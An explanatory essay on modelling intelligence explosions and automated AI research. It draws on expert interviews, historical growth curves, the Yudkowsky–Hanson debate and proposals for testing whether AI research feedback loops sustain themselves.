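Interviewing experts doesn't require choosing an arbitrary curve. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

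Eleven people mentioned computing power as an obstacle, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having the ideas harder. But we can't tell from a list of obstacles how much each one slows progress, or whether growth in the AI workforce would outweigh them all.

The interviews also show that a verbal definition can hide a disagreement. Field and colleagues told participants that in an intelligence explosion AI builds better AI, "faster and better than the last time", which results in exponential growth. Exponential growth means p = 1, but a researcher who expected p = 2 and a singularity could also accept this definition. Anyone who writes an equation has to choose between the two values.

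The numbers also don't represent AI researchers in general. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. Participants suggested that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the leading companies, and that those companies have reasons to exaggerate.

Some of the participants' intuitions were already simple mathematical models. One participant thought that about five more doublings in task length might bring AI to 40-hour tasks, and that "you can put it on a calendar". Five doublings take 20 months if each takes four months, and 35 months if each takes seven. Writing out the calculation at least lets others ask which doubling time the participant assumed.

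### What a good fit can show

One way to avoid guesses is to rely on data alone. The population curve that von Foerster and his co-authors published in 1960 was based on two thousand years of data. In its simplest form, the curve makes world population inversely proportional to the time left until 13 November 2026, so the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The table shows when this rule, starting from three billion people in 1960, predicts each further billion, and when the population actually reached it.

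| Year | Population from the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.8 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 5.1 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 7.3 billion | 6 billion |
| 2011 | 13 billion | 7 billion |
| 2022 | 50 billion | 8 billion |

In 1987, 27 years after its publication, the curve was still within about 5% of the actual population, but the trend that made it fail had begun two decades earlier. On the curve, the percentage growth rate has to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.5% in 1987 and 25% in 2022. The real growth rate peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and then fell, because families had fewer children as countries grew richer and women gained access to education and contraception. Checking only the total population in 1987 would have made the theory look accurate.

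The economist Michael Kremer studied the same pattern in 1993. According to Ord's summary, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which is the p = 2 equation. He explained this with equations in which population and technology drive each other's growth, because more people have more ideas and better technology can support more people.

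A model with a mechanism can explain why the 1960 curve failed. Economic output kept growing, but families stopped turning the extra output into extra children, which broke the feedback loop. The population figures don't show that additional people stopped having useful ideas. The models of automated AI research keep the link from researchers to ideas but replace births with copies of software, which a company can make as soon as it has the computing power. The curve's failure is therefore weak evidence against those models. They would fail if extra AI researchers stopped adding much to progress, for example because there weren't enough chips for their experiments.

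### Trends and causes

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how far one can trust a trend. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson the view, which Hanson had not confirmed, that the world's economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever people reinvested the gains from their discoveries, and that there is no reason to expect anything different when some of the clever workers are machines. On this view, growth would speed up gradually, but the total increase could be large. Hanson has predicted that the world's economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

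Yudkowsky objects that the trend comes from a period when nobody could use their gains to build a bigger or faster brain. He challenges Hanson's approach with the Lucas critique, economists' warning that a pattern in past data may disappear once the conditions behind it change.

His best example is the Chicago nuclear pile. As Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in six-inch steps, the neutron count rose after each step and then levelled off. Before a further step, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep rising, because he had calculated how many new neutrons each neutron would produce. Anyone extrapolating from the graph would have expected it to level off again. The earlier steps follow the same 1/(1 − s) rule as an AI feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself, and the rule gives no finite level once s reaches 1.

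Fermi could contradict the trend because he had measurements of neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking in comparable detail. AI 2027's extension of METR's trend worked well for a year, but its authors soon revised the causal part of the model, which represented how much AI helps research. Full automation of AI research would change the conditions behind every existing trend, so extrapolation is least reliable for the period people most want to forecast. Modellers also have to guess most of their parameters for that period.

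Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down a curve for the returns on thinking and state which historical observations would refute it. One of his examples is an "intelligence fizzle", in which effort w produces a result of only log(w). An AI that puts in 1,000 units of effort gains 6.908 units of ability. If it adds these to its effort and tries again, the result rises only to 6.915, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky thinks his dates for human evolution rule out returns this poor. Opponents who disagree know that they need to dispute either the dates or the comparison with evolution.

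### What the models add

Some of the most useful results don't require anyone to guess the probability of an explosion. For example, the growth models show that research doesn't have to slow down as ideas get harder to find, and the figures for computer chips provide a case where it didn't. To conclude that AI research must slow down, a critic has to argue that each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

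Models can also show that a debate is focused on the wrong parameter. Ord's work on singularities showed that whether AI could improve itself without limit depends more on how long each improvement takes than on how large it is. People who debate this question usually discuss the size of the improvements, and until recently hardly any of the models included the time they take.

A model can help researchers decide which parameters to measure first. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of efficiency progress ranked first. Such rankings still involve guesswork, because a parameter can rank first simply by having the widest assumed range. But a ranking can be much less accurate than a forecast and still be useful to a laboratory. If Tadepalli is roughly right, measuring efficiency carefully is a good use of the laboratory's time whether the true chance of an explosion is 20% or 80%.

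Finally, a model can turn a vague claim into one that can be proved wrong. "AI is now improving itself" is hard to refute, since almost any contribution from AI could count. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a gain in research productivity of about 15% per point on Epoch's index if r is 1, is much easier to test. A company could randomly assign some teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much research they complete. If the newer model scored one point higher but its teams completed only 3% more research, anyone who still believed the loop sustained itself would have to argue that r was about five.
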